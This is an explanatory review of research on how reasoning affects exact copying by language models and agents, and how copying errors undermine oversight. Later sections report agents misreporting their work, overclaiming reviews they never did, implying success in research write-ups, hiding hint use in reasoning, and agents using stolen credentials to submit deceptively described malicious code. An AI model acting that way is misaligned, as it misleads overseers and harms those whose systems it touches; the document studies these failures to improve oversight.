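Part of such an increase could come from guessing. Suppose someone recalls seven words from a list of twelve, six of them correctly. The experimenter then asks for twelve words, so the person adds five guesses that fit the list's theme. If two of the guesses are right, the number of correct words rises from six to eight, but the share of answers that are correct falls from 86% to 67%. The person has lowered their standard for writing a word down, with no change in memory. An instruction to leave no gaps in a transcript could similarly encourage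 a model to guess.

Guesses can also become false memories. In 1998 Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students part of a film, then pressed them to answer questions about events that were not in it. A week later, some remembered their invented answers as things they had seen, and the younger children did so most often. Lower standards alone can't easily explain this, because the researchers were by then asking which events had really been in the film.

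The closest parallel in a model is when it writes down a tentative reading early and later treats it as established, as gpt-oss-20b did when it went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty. The reasons may differ, because a person can forget where an idea came from, while a model still has the word "maybe" in its context. In transcription, a model could also look at the image again, whereas Ackil and Zaragoza's participants could not rewatch the film.

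### More time with the words

Extra time can have the opposite effect if people spend it looking at the source. McDermott and Watson (2001), in *The rise and fall of false recall*, showed people lists of 16 words related to a missing word, such as "bed" and "yawn" for "sleep". The researchers varied how long each word appeared, from 20 milliseconds to 5 seconds. People falsely recalled the missing word more often at 250 milliseconds than at 20, but less often as the time increased from 1 to 5 seconds.

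In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, a quarter of a second may be enough to store the gist of a list but not a good verbatim trace. McDermott and Watson argue that one process can't easily account for both the rise and the fall, and they propose two processes.

They also used lists of words that sounded like the missing word, such as "sweep" and "sleet". False recall on these lists was extremely high at the fastest speed and fell as the time increased. This result is more relevant to "owl" and "own", which differ by one letter and have no common theme. More time with the source seems to help with such words.

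Time to answer also matters. In 2001 Aaron Benjamin presented some word lists once and others three times, then asked people whether particular words had been on them, including a missing word that fit each list's theme. Seeing a list three times made people less likely to accept the missing word when they could take their time, but more likely to accept it when they had to answer quickly. Repetition had apparently strengthened both the theme and the memory of the actual words, but people needed time to use that memory to reject the missing word.

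However, attending to meaning while the words are in view can still cause errors later. *False recall and false recognition induced by presentation of associated words* (2001) found that people who had processed word lists for meaning later produced more false memories than people who had processed them superficially.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that checking the source helps and elaborating without it hurts. Benjamin's participants benefited from extra thought after the lists were gone, because they still remembered the words well. The people who thought about meaning did worse even though they had the words in front of them. What people compare seems to matter more than how long they think. This suggests that a model is less likely to replace a doubtful word with a more plausible one if it uses a hundred tokens to spell the word out than if it uses them to discuss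 what the sentence means, even though the source is in its context either way.

### Describing a face

The best-tested case of thought harming memory is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes it harder to recognise. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

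Later experiments found smaller effects or none. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using the original film and line-up, and published the results as *Registered Replication Report*. People watched the 44-second film and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes. Finally, they looked at eight faces and either chose one or said the robber was not present.

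In the first round, 31 laboratories accidentally put the description before the crossword instead of after it. That order matched another of the 1990 experiments, except that the original delay was 10 minutes. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order. The table shows how much describing the robber changed the share of people who identified him.

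| When people described the robber | 1990 result | 2014 result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film | −22 points | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| After the crossword, just before the line-up | −25 points | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. In the second round, all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction. Changing the order altered both the time between film and description and the time between description and line-up, so the experiment can't show which delay was responsible.

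It also does not show that describing the robber distorted the memory of his face. Among people who failed to identify him, those who had described him were more likely than the others to answer that he was not there, and less likely to choose an innocent person. They may only have become more cautious. The robber was in every line-up, so caution could only lower their score. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without him to distinguish the two explanations. Tests of copying similarly need to distinguish failing to transcribe a word from replacing it, because a model that marks a faint word as illegible has done only the first.

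Words also describe faces much less precisely than they describe text. "Brown hair and a thin nose" fits many people, whereas "o-w-l" identifies one word. Verbal overshadowing is therefore a better warning about a model that summarises a page before transcribing it than about one that spells out a word.

### Tasks on which thinking harms both people and models

Findings like these led Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, to test whether reasoning also harms models on tasks where deliberation harms people. They chose six such tasks, and models did worse on three of them when they reasoned, as Ku and colleagues describe. In the first, models had to judge whether strings of letters followed an artificial grammar, after seeing examples but not the rules. In the second, they had to recognise a face among others that fitted the same description. In the third, they had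 to learn labels for a set of items that mostly followed a rule but included exceptions.

The largest reported drop was on the artificial grammars, where OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o. The two models were trained separately, but scores also fell when a single model was asked to reason step by step.

The harm did not consistently carry over to models on the other three tasks, which involved judging whether statements were logically consistent, using spatial intuition, and choosing between options with many features. Liu, Geng and colleagues expected a human weakness to predict a model's only where both have the relevant limitation. For instance, a person comparing several flats may lose track of their features while talking through the choice, but a model still has the full list in its prompt. A model copying text from its prompt has the same advantage.

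Of the three harms that carried over to models, the one on the task with exceptions gives the clearest reason to expect more substitution. People who try to explain a set of examples look for a general rule, then apply it even to the cases that break it. An altered word is also an exception to a pattern. But the task required models to learn labels from feedback over many trials, while a model copying a text has the exception in front of it.

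The result on artificial grammars could instead suggest that reasoning reduces substitution. People do best on that task by relying on a vague sense of which strings look right, and explicit reasoning interferes with it. When a model copies "owl", similar learned associations favour "own". If reasoning makes a model rely less on these associations, it could lower accuracy on the grammars and still reduce substitution.

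*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed up a similar idea. Tests of implicit bias measure learned associations, such as those between social groups and stereotyped traits, so they may depend on the same kind of statistical learning as the grammars. Reasoning reduced the measured bias only in some cases, and the experiments revealed important limits to the comparison with statistical learning. The results give some support to the idea that reasoning can weaken a model's habitual associations, but they don't show that it does so in every task.

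The amount of thought is even harder to compare between people and models than the effects of thought. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested R1 on sentences that people find hard to process. Some were comparative illusions, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until you try to work out what it means. R1 reasoned longer about these sentences than about ordinary control sentences, as the human results would suggest. But even for the controls, it commonly wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes around 3,000. Human experiments can therefore help researchers choose which kinds of thinking to compare in a test of copying, but not work out how many reasoning tokens correspond to a few more seconds of human thought.

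## Copying in tool use and ways to make it exact

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools (other programs) and reading their results. Most calls require it to copy something, such as a file name or a number, and later steps use that copy. Some tools reject a wrong copy immediately, but others accept it, and the error ends up in the agent's report. Developers can prevent many of these errors by having a program do the copying.

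### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why last night's export of customer records was incomplete, correct the settings and report back. The log file's name is misspelled as "custmer.log". The table lists what the model has to retype, with an invented copying error for each item.

| Text the model retypes | Copying error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File path, "custmer.log" | "customer.log" | "File not found", unless that file exists too |
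| The export's 40-character identifier | One wrong character | "Unknown job", almost certainly |
| A command with an unusual option | The usual option | The command runs but does something else |
| The line to be edited, containing "recieve_all" | "receive_all" | The edit fails |
| The new version of that line | "receive_all" | The edit succeeds and breaks the setting |
| A figure from the log, 9,998 records | 10,000 records | The error passes unseen |
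| A quotation from the log | A corrected spelling | The error passes unseen |

A wrong path or identifier usually causes an error message, because another program looks up the exact string. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a Llama model used the made-up job number 12345 in 75 attempts to download a result, and all 75 failed. An error in a short identifier is more likely to go unnoticed, since a customer number with two digits swapped may belong to another customer. If the agent is writing to a file rather than reading it and uses the wrong name "customer.log", the tool may create a second file without reporting an error.

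A program can also check a command before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks syntax, program names and options on 9,930 commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The checker would miss the error in the table, because the usual option is valid.

Many coding agents edit files by search and replace. The model writes out the old text and the new text, and the tool replaces one with the other. If the old text has to match the file exactly, the edit fails when the model corrects a misspelling while copying it. The new text often repeats most of the old text, but the tool doesn't check that the model copied those parts exactly.

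No step in this task checks the figures in the report against the log. Longer runs of data carry the same risk. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* also asked models to turn a series of measurements into a Python list, as an agent might before plotting it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all miscopied a substantial share of the lists. Some of the data rose and fell in regular waves, so a plot with one wave missing would look normal.

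### How copying errors add up

If every character has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, then for a copy of n characters

P(perfect copy) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each character has an independent 0.1% chance of being miscopied, a model will copy a 40-character identifier correctly 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰). It will get ten such identifiers all right 67% of the time, and a 2,000-character passage about 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). To copy that passage perfectly 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 200,000 characters.

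Real errors cluster in difficult places rather than occurring independently. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark for copying contracts and code, measured how much higher the correct token scored than the best alternative. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was large for most correctly copied tokens and small where errors occurred. The number of odd spellings or repetitions in a passage may therefore matter more than its length. Suppose 90% of 2,000-character passages have no difficult places and are copied perfectly, while each of the others gets 20 errors. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but 90% of the copies are perfect, instead of the 14% expected if errors were independent.

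A single failure can also produce thousands of wrong characters. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's, its answer was 79,984 characters long.

Retries help less when errors cluster. If errors were independent, the chance of getting the 40-character identifier wrong three times in a row would be about 0.04³, or 0.006%. But if a model's prior favours "customer.log", it does so on every attempt. A failed attempt may also make another error more likely, because it stays in the context, where the model can copy it. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context.

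*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model had four possible tool calls, one of which would fail. The probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The text's effect weakened with size among these models, so larger models may be less affected.

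*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports the largest test of damage over many steps. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 professions, asked for an edit and then asked for its reversal. One task was to split an accounting ledger by type of expense and merge it again. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten such round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had lost 25% of the content on average. Stronger models have appeared since.

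The simple formula can also be misleading here. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have scored 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten, but it scored 71.5%. The first round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points in 13.9% of its runs. If that risk had been constant and independent across round trips, 78% of runs would have had such a drop by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents and edits are evidently much harder than others. Across the models, these large drops caused about 80% of the total damage.

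The score covers every kind of damage to a document's content, including arithmetic errors and misfiled entries, so it is weak evidence about substitution. In the best models, most of the loss came from altered content, while weaker models mainly deleted content. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions because the document still looks complete.

### Invented calls

The best-known evidence that reasoning harms agents comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on questions written for 296 tools, such as one that tells the current time in a particular town, but withheld the right tool. The model had either no tool or an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and should have said that it couldn't answer. The table shows how often it instead invented a tool or misused the one it had.

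| Model | No tool, thinking off | No tool, thinking on | Unsuitable tool, thinking off | Unsuitable tool, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The comparison uses the same model and questions, so it is good evidence about the effect of thinking, but only one of the four differences is large. Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to about four questions.

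Training had a much bigger effect. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, once with written reasoning before each call and once without. With no tool available, the original model failed on 34.8% of questions, the one trained without reasoning on 41.4% and the one trained with reasoning on 90.2%. The training was otherwise the same, so they attribute the difference mainly to the reasoning step. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the task far better, reaching a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. It may call tools more readily partly because it learned more thoroughly that calling them is rewarded. Training on school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised the failure rate.

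Thinking can also prevent a bad tool call. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that needed information from a video and called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist. Without thinking, it kept retrying the call. With thinking, it noticed that the tool was missing and found another way to get the information.

These experiments don't measure substitution, because an invented call has no source text that the model could have copied. A model could often invent calls and still copy real results exactly. The experiments do support a broader concern that training a model to reason its way to an answer can make it less likely to stop when it lacks what it needs to answer.

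### Altered and missing results

An altered result is closer to substitution, because the agent reports something other than what the tool returned. In the study with the made-up job number, a tool sometimes replied that a job's identifier was unknown in the place where the agent had looked. In 102 replies, Qwen 3 32B and a Mistral model told the user that the job didn't exist. Qwen 2.5 72B never did this. The false statement is a natural reading of "unknown", and a user would have no reason to doubt it.

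A model's expectation is sometimes more accurate than a tool's result. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated data and tool errors among the reasons a result may contradict what a model has learned. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which agents adopt a corrupted but plausible result from a web search, a code executor or another model. An agent that copied every result exactly would pass on these errors. When a returned value looks wrong, the agent should report it unchanged and say separately that it looks wrong.

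If a tool returns nothing usable, any value the model supplies is an invention. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash request values such as an account balance from a tool that always returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value as real or gave a false reason for not having one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value. The 14.1% includes replies that copied a corrupted value such as "#Zx!!" exactly and presented it as the balance, so the model invented values in fewer than 14.1% of cases.

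Sethi and colleagues cut the error rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse. They did not vary the amount of reasoning, but this short check was enough to prevent most of the errors.

### Search answers that distort their sources

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions to ten models from five companies that search the web and cite pages in their answers. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini rate how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted the source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model, and GPT-5's was 42.3%.

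One small model produced all the ratings, though it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the pages. Some citations may also have failed because the downloaded page differed from the extract the citing model had seen.

Citations tended to be either fully supported or wholly unsupported, and few had partial errors such as a dropped qualification. Most failures therefore look more like claims that were invented or attached to the wrong page than like substitution. The test included standard and reasoning versions of some models, and models from the same company had similar results, so the companies' search systems probably matter more than how long a model reasons.

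### Letting a program do the copying

The most reliable remedy is to have the model specify what to copy and a program copy it. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model works with live Python objects by name. In the export task, it could pass on "log.record_count" without typing 9,998. It could also write that name in a report as a placeholder for a program to fill in. The model can still choose the wrong name. A name that doesn't exist causes an error, but one that does exist, such as "log.expected_count", would put 10,000 in the report without an error.

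References also help with data that is too large to paste into a prompt. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) tested a system that gave the model a reference of a few digits and let it look up parts of the data as needed. This system answered questions about large networks that the version with pasted data could not answer.

But a model that receives only a reference may not read the right part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) had agents run a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report cut to a fixed length, while others received a table of contents and could choose which sections to read. Both groups computed the right value about equally often, but those with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often.

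A model can specify edits by line number, but plain line numbers are dangerous because the file may have changed since the model read it. In Althoubi's tests, moving the text by one line made 99.1% of such edits corrupt the file without warning. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the developer Can Boluk reports results from changing only the edit tool. His method, described in *Hashline Edit Format*, gives each line a number and a two-character code computed from its content. The model writes "replace line 2:f1", and the tool rejects the edit if the line no longer has that code. If the codes are hexadecimal, as "f1" suggests, a changed line would keep its old code by chance about one time in 256.

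According to Inventive HQ's *oh my pi hash anchored editing*, this method raised Grok Code Fast 1's success rate from 6.7% to 68.3%. The size of the gain suggests that the model had mostly been failing at the old edit format, not at programming. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, needed 61% fewer output tokens. The method does not protect the new text that a model writes, so the model can still correct a spelling there that should have stayed.

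Tools don't prevent copying errors if the agent keeps retyping the text. Laban and colleagues let four models read files, write files and run code, and the models did about 6 points more damage to the documents on average than they did without tools. Even GPT-5.4, which used code most, wrote out the file text itself in about half of its edits.

### Exact-match checks

When the model does have to retype text, a program can compare the copy with the source. Althoubi found that search-and-replace edits requiring an exact, unique match never changed the wrong place, but only 17.6% of them still worked after the file's layout changed. Accepting near matches raised this to 97.7%, but 2.3% of edits then went to the wrong place. That share was 39% when one edit changed two places.

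The copied text must also be unique in the file, or search and replace may change the wrong occurrence. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search and replace with correct edits, which ruled out copying errors, and the method still produced the intended file only 81–94% of the time. In one set of 97 edits, all 11 failures happened because the old text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first occurrence.

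If the model has substituted a word, near matching can also write that word into the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine ways of matching, from exact to very loose, and then uses the file's own text as the old text. Suppose the model writes "receive_all" instead of a setting's real name in both the old and the new version of a line. An exact match would fail and expose the mistake, but a loose match finds the right line, and the edit silently renames the setting. The tool could avoid this by applying only the differences between the model's two versions.

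Programs can check a report in a similar way, by searching the tool results for every quotation and figure in it. This would catch a quotation whose spelling the agent had corrected. It would miss an incorrect "10,000 records" if the log gave 10,000 as the expected number, and it would wrongly flag any figure the agent had calculated itself.

### Quotations limited to the source

In a stricter method, while the model is writing a quotation, a program blocks every token that would not continue a passage of the source. If the source contains "building a bridge of their owl", the model can only write "owl" after "building a bridge of their", however likely "own" would otherwise be.

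Few researchers work on quotation. Of 134 papers on evidence in generated text that Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed, 13% dealt with quoting. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared this constraint with two alternatives. One was simply to ask for exact quotations. The other let the model write freely and then replaced its quotation with the most similar passage in the source, if the two were similar enough:

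similarity = words found in both / words found in either

The similarity threshold was 0.7. If a model quotes the nine-word sentence about the bridge with "own" for "owl", the two versions share eight of the ten different words they contain, a similarity of 0.8, so the program restores "owl". The same error in the shorter "a bridge of their owl" gives a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67, so the program finds no match. If two contract clauses differ only in a number, the program could also pick the wrong one.

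Yeginbergen and colleagues scored the quotations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with the correct evidence. On one set of general questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 when simply asked, 55.1 with the constraint and 61.9 with the replacement. On biomedical questions, Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method. Both methods can supply the source's exact words, but neither ensures that the model chooses the right passage.

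Zhang and colleagues use a gentler method called CopyGen. When the model's output matches part of the source, CopyGen proposes the source text that comes next and slightly adjusts the model's scores where the choice is close. In three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, it increased the share of perfect copies by a relative 35% or so, which would raise a rate of 40% to 54%. It also made generation faster. But it requires access to the model's internal states, so people who use a model through a company's service can't add it. They can still run a replacement step on the finished text.

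### Re-reading the source and reasoning less

An agent can also re-read the source just before copying. *AT-AT* (2026) presents a method for improving tool descriptions using records of agents' work. One of the revised descriptions includes an instruction to re-read the file after a failed edit and copy the exact bytes. The method changed several instructions at once, so the effect of this one is unknown. Re-reading uses extra tokens, but it is essential when the file has changed or a summary has replaced it in the context. It can't help when a model has "doctro" in its context and still writes "doctor".

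Whether a model repeats a failed call also depends on what remains of the attempt in its context. In Gumaan's small models, replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase in the call's probability. An instruction not to repeat the call had no such effect. Deleting the attempt produced the most repetition, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the error.

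The remaining option is to reason less while copying. An agent could reason as long as it needs to find a passage, then make a separate request for the copy at the lowest effort. This requires an extra call, and some recent models don't allow users to turn thinking off. Its benefit for agents is untested. If longer reasoning proves harmless, reasoning less will only save tokens. If longer reasoning makes copies more faithful, as it did when models repeated sentences containing mistakes, reasoning less will make them less faithful. References, exact-match checks and quotations limited to the source would work in either case, because they don't depend on why the model made the error. Re-reading would also still help when a source has changed or left the context.

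Failed exact-match edits could help show whether longer reasoning makes models replace text with more plausible text. Each failure leaves a record of what the model wrote, which can be compared with the text in the file. A developer could assign effort levels at random, so that harder tasks don't systematically get more reasoning, and count how many failures at each level were substitutions of this kind.

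## Oversight that relies on a model's account of a text

People who supervise AI systems can't read everything the systems produce, so they often rely on what a model writes about it. A developer reads an agent's closing report and skips the tool results. A safety team has a model grade thousands of transcripts, then reads only the lines the model quotes. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an auditing tool in which one model runs a scenario, a second is tested without being told it is a test, and a third scores the finished transcript. After an incident, investigators may have models summarise the logs and draft parts of the write-up. In all these cases, someone may act on a model's wording without checking it against the source.

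### Odd lines in a long log

Substitution replaces unusual text with more usual text, and overseers are mostly looking for the unusual. Suppose 20 lines in a 10,000-line log are odd, perhaps because they contain an unfamiliar host name or a rarely used command option. A model copies every ordinary line correctly but replaces two of the odd lines with their ordinary counterparts. The copy is 99.98% accurate, but the substitution rate is 10% if the odd lines count as the altered items.

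If the two errors had fallen on random lines, an average of 0.004 odd lines would have been lost (2 × 20/10,000). Substitution loses two, which is 500 times as many, for the same total accuracy. Spot checks don't help much either. Someone who compares 100 random lines with the original has about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the changes, and would have to compare about 7,800 lines for a 95% chance.

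One in ten is a high rate for clear text. The small model Qwen3.5-4B restored about 0.8% of scrambled words on clean page images, and at that rate the log would lose an odd line about one time in six.

Several traces of the same incident offer less protection when the model's errors are correlated. If a break-in produces three odd lines with the same strange host name, and the model has a 10% chance of losing each line, the chance of losing all three could be close to 10%. It would be one in a thousand if the errors were independent.

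A grader told to look for cheating may come to expect incriminating wording, especially after a page of reasoning about how the agent probably cheated. Substituting that wording for the actual text could make a harmless line look worse.

### What agents misreport

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

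They sorted a separate set of 339 claims by type. Each came from a case in which a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated success and only 13% misreported an observation, the type most likely to include substitutions. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory listing showed ten. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line that ended "No fixes applied", then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The second agent's claim was a natural reading of the summary line and didn't replace any text the agent could see.

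The 13% is a poor guide to errors that nobody notices. Users tend to challenge a report when the software still doesn't work, but they have no such warning when a model tidies up a line it quotes.

A model can reasonably report some things that it expects but hasn't checked. One agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. It hadn't checked, but the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but someone reading only the report couldn't tell that the agent had inferred it.

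Agents also report on text they never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 53% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27%.

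Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. This affects an overseer much as a normalised line does, because an unread file appears to have no defects. The cause is different, since the agent had no source text to replace.

Overstated results can have other causes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better result achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

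This does not show that substitution caused the overstatement. Fable 5 had described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it had an accurate description and left most of it out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. To find substitutions, someone would have to compare each figure and quotation in the write-ups with the experiment logs.

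### Models that read on the overseer's behalf

In July 2026, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside investigators studied about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another overlooked a large amount of data when making a figure, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time.

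One error was similar to dropping an odd line from a text. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private repository and had given the code a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and suspects that its summaries were too charitable. The summaries may also have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so the errors may not all have made events look more ordinary.

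These are failures of judgement in summaries, and the investigators give no count of altered quotations. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

A grader does better when it can compare an account with the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three model judges the same texts with and without the source. In one dataset, access to the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty items and the accuracy on sound ones, so guessing scores 50%.

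In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer until it was also given the passages, one of which contained a price range. A normalised line also looks right until someone compares it with the original.

The judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. Excerpts could therefore be enough to check a summary's claims, but not to find its omissions. If someone selects the excerpts by their similarity to those claims, the judge may never see an odd line that the summary omits.

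Kumar and colleagues also numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for each complaint, which cut false complaints by about 14%. They did not measure how accurately the judges quoted. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes seven models as surprisingly good at extracting quotations from news articles, but these models weren't grading anything.

How often graders misquote is therefore still unknown. The nearest figures are the pass rates of 66% to 100% for models quoting medical guidelines. Graders may do worse on transcripts, which contain more code, typos and unusual names than the guidelines do.

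### Quotations that a program checks

Some oversight designs don't rely on the model to quote accurately. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who hasn't read the source decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a program checks every quotation against the source and labels it verified or unverified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) instructs the judge not to trust unverified quotations.

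The program ignores capital letters and punctuation, which is sensible for the stories in that experiment. In a log, this would hide real changes, because "1.5" would match "15" and "-1" would match "1". But under a strict check, the judge will distrust a passage that supports the right answer if the debater defending that answer writes "own" for "owl".

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asks debaters to give a web address with each piece of evidence. A checker then knows where to look, but a person or program still has to compare the debater's wording with the source.

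Checking a grader's quotations cannot reveal an odd line that the grader never quotes. Suppose a transcript contains the file name "custmer.log", and the unusual name is a clue. If the grader reads it as "customer.log" from the start, it has nothing to report, so there is no quotation to check.

Overseers need some evidence that no model has reworded. For example, a program could list the file names that occur only once in a log and copy the lines containing them directly into the report. Smyth and colleagues did something similar by having a program work out from the tool records which files an agent had seen, then giving the model grader that list along with the agent's report.

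### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers call reasoning faithful in two senses. It is faithful to the source if whatever it quotes or restates matches the text, and faithful to the process if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Substitution makes reasoning unfaithful to the source, but most research on "faithful reasoning" is about faithfulness to the process.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to exam questions and examined cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, but the models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, so difficulty may explain both the length and the omission.

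*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on reasoning length because it varied the reasoning budget for a single model. The study used 7,400 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and changed the facts to fit, giving one film release dates that ranged from 1987 to 2013. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on 16.3% of the pairs without extended thinking, 3.2% with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 7.4% with 64,000.

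A little reasoning therefore helped, but a much larger budget undid some of the gain. In some cases the model had declined to answer at the lower budget because it lacked the information, but invented reasons for an answer at the higher one. This explains only part of the rise, since the rate at 64,000 tokens would still be 6.0% without the 104 pairs on which the model had sometimes declined at the lower budget. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning could accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer.

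Neither study shows whether longer reasoning leads to more substitution. The film's release date was not in the prompt, so the model had no date to copy. A model can also show one of the two kinds of faithfulness without the other. For example, it may quote a contract perfectly in its reasoning but choose an answer because of a hint it never mentions. It may also misread "owl" as "own" and openly explain how it relied on "own".

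### Longer reasoning in a grader

More reasoning could make a grader's verdicts better and its quotations worse, or it could improve both. Verdicts have improved as models have. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI checkers find errors in policy research papers. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them, and in July 2026 a model reached 99% on a set with one error per item. But this compares different models, not different amounts of reasoning, and a checker can identify a faulty calculation without quoting it exactly.

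Some evidence suggests that a model can judge well while having to cite evidence for its judgements. Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to detect unfaithful claims by looking for particular kinds of error and to support each judgement with excerpts from the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when simply asked to find them. The claims it flagged were also more often unfaithful (91% compared with 79%). However, the two sets of instructions differed in several ways, and the researchers did not vary the reasoning budget or check whether the excerpts matched the records word for word.

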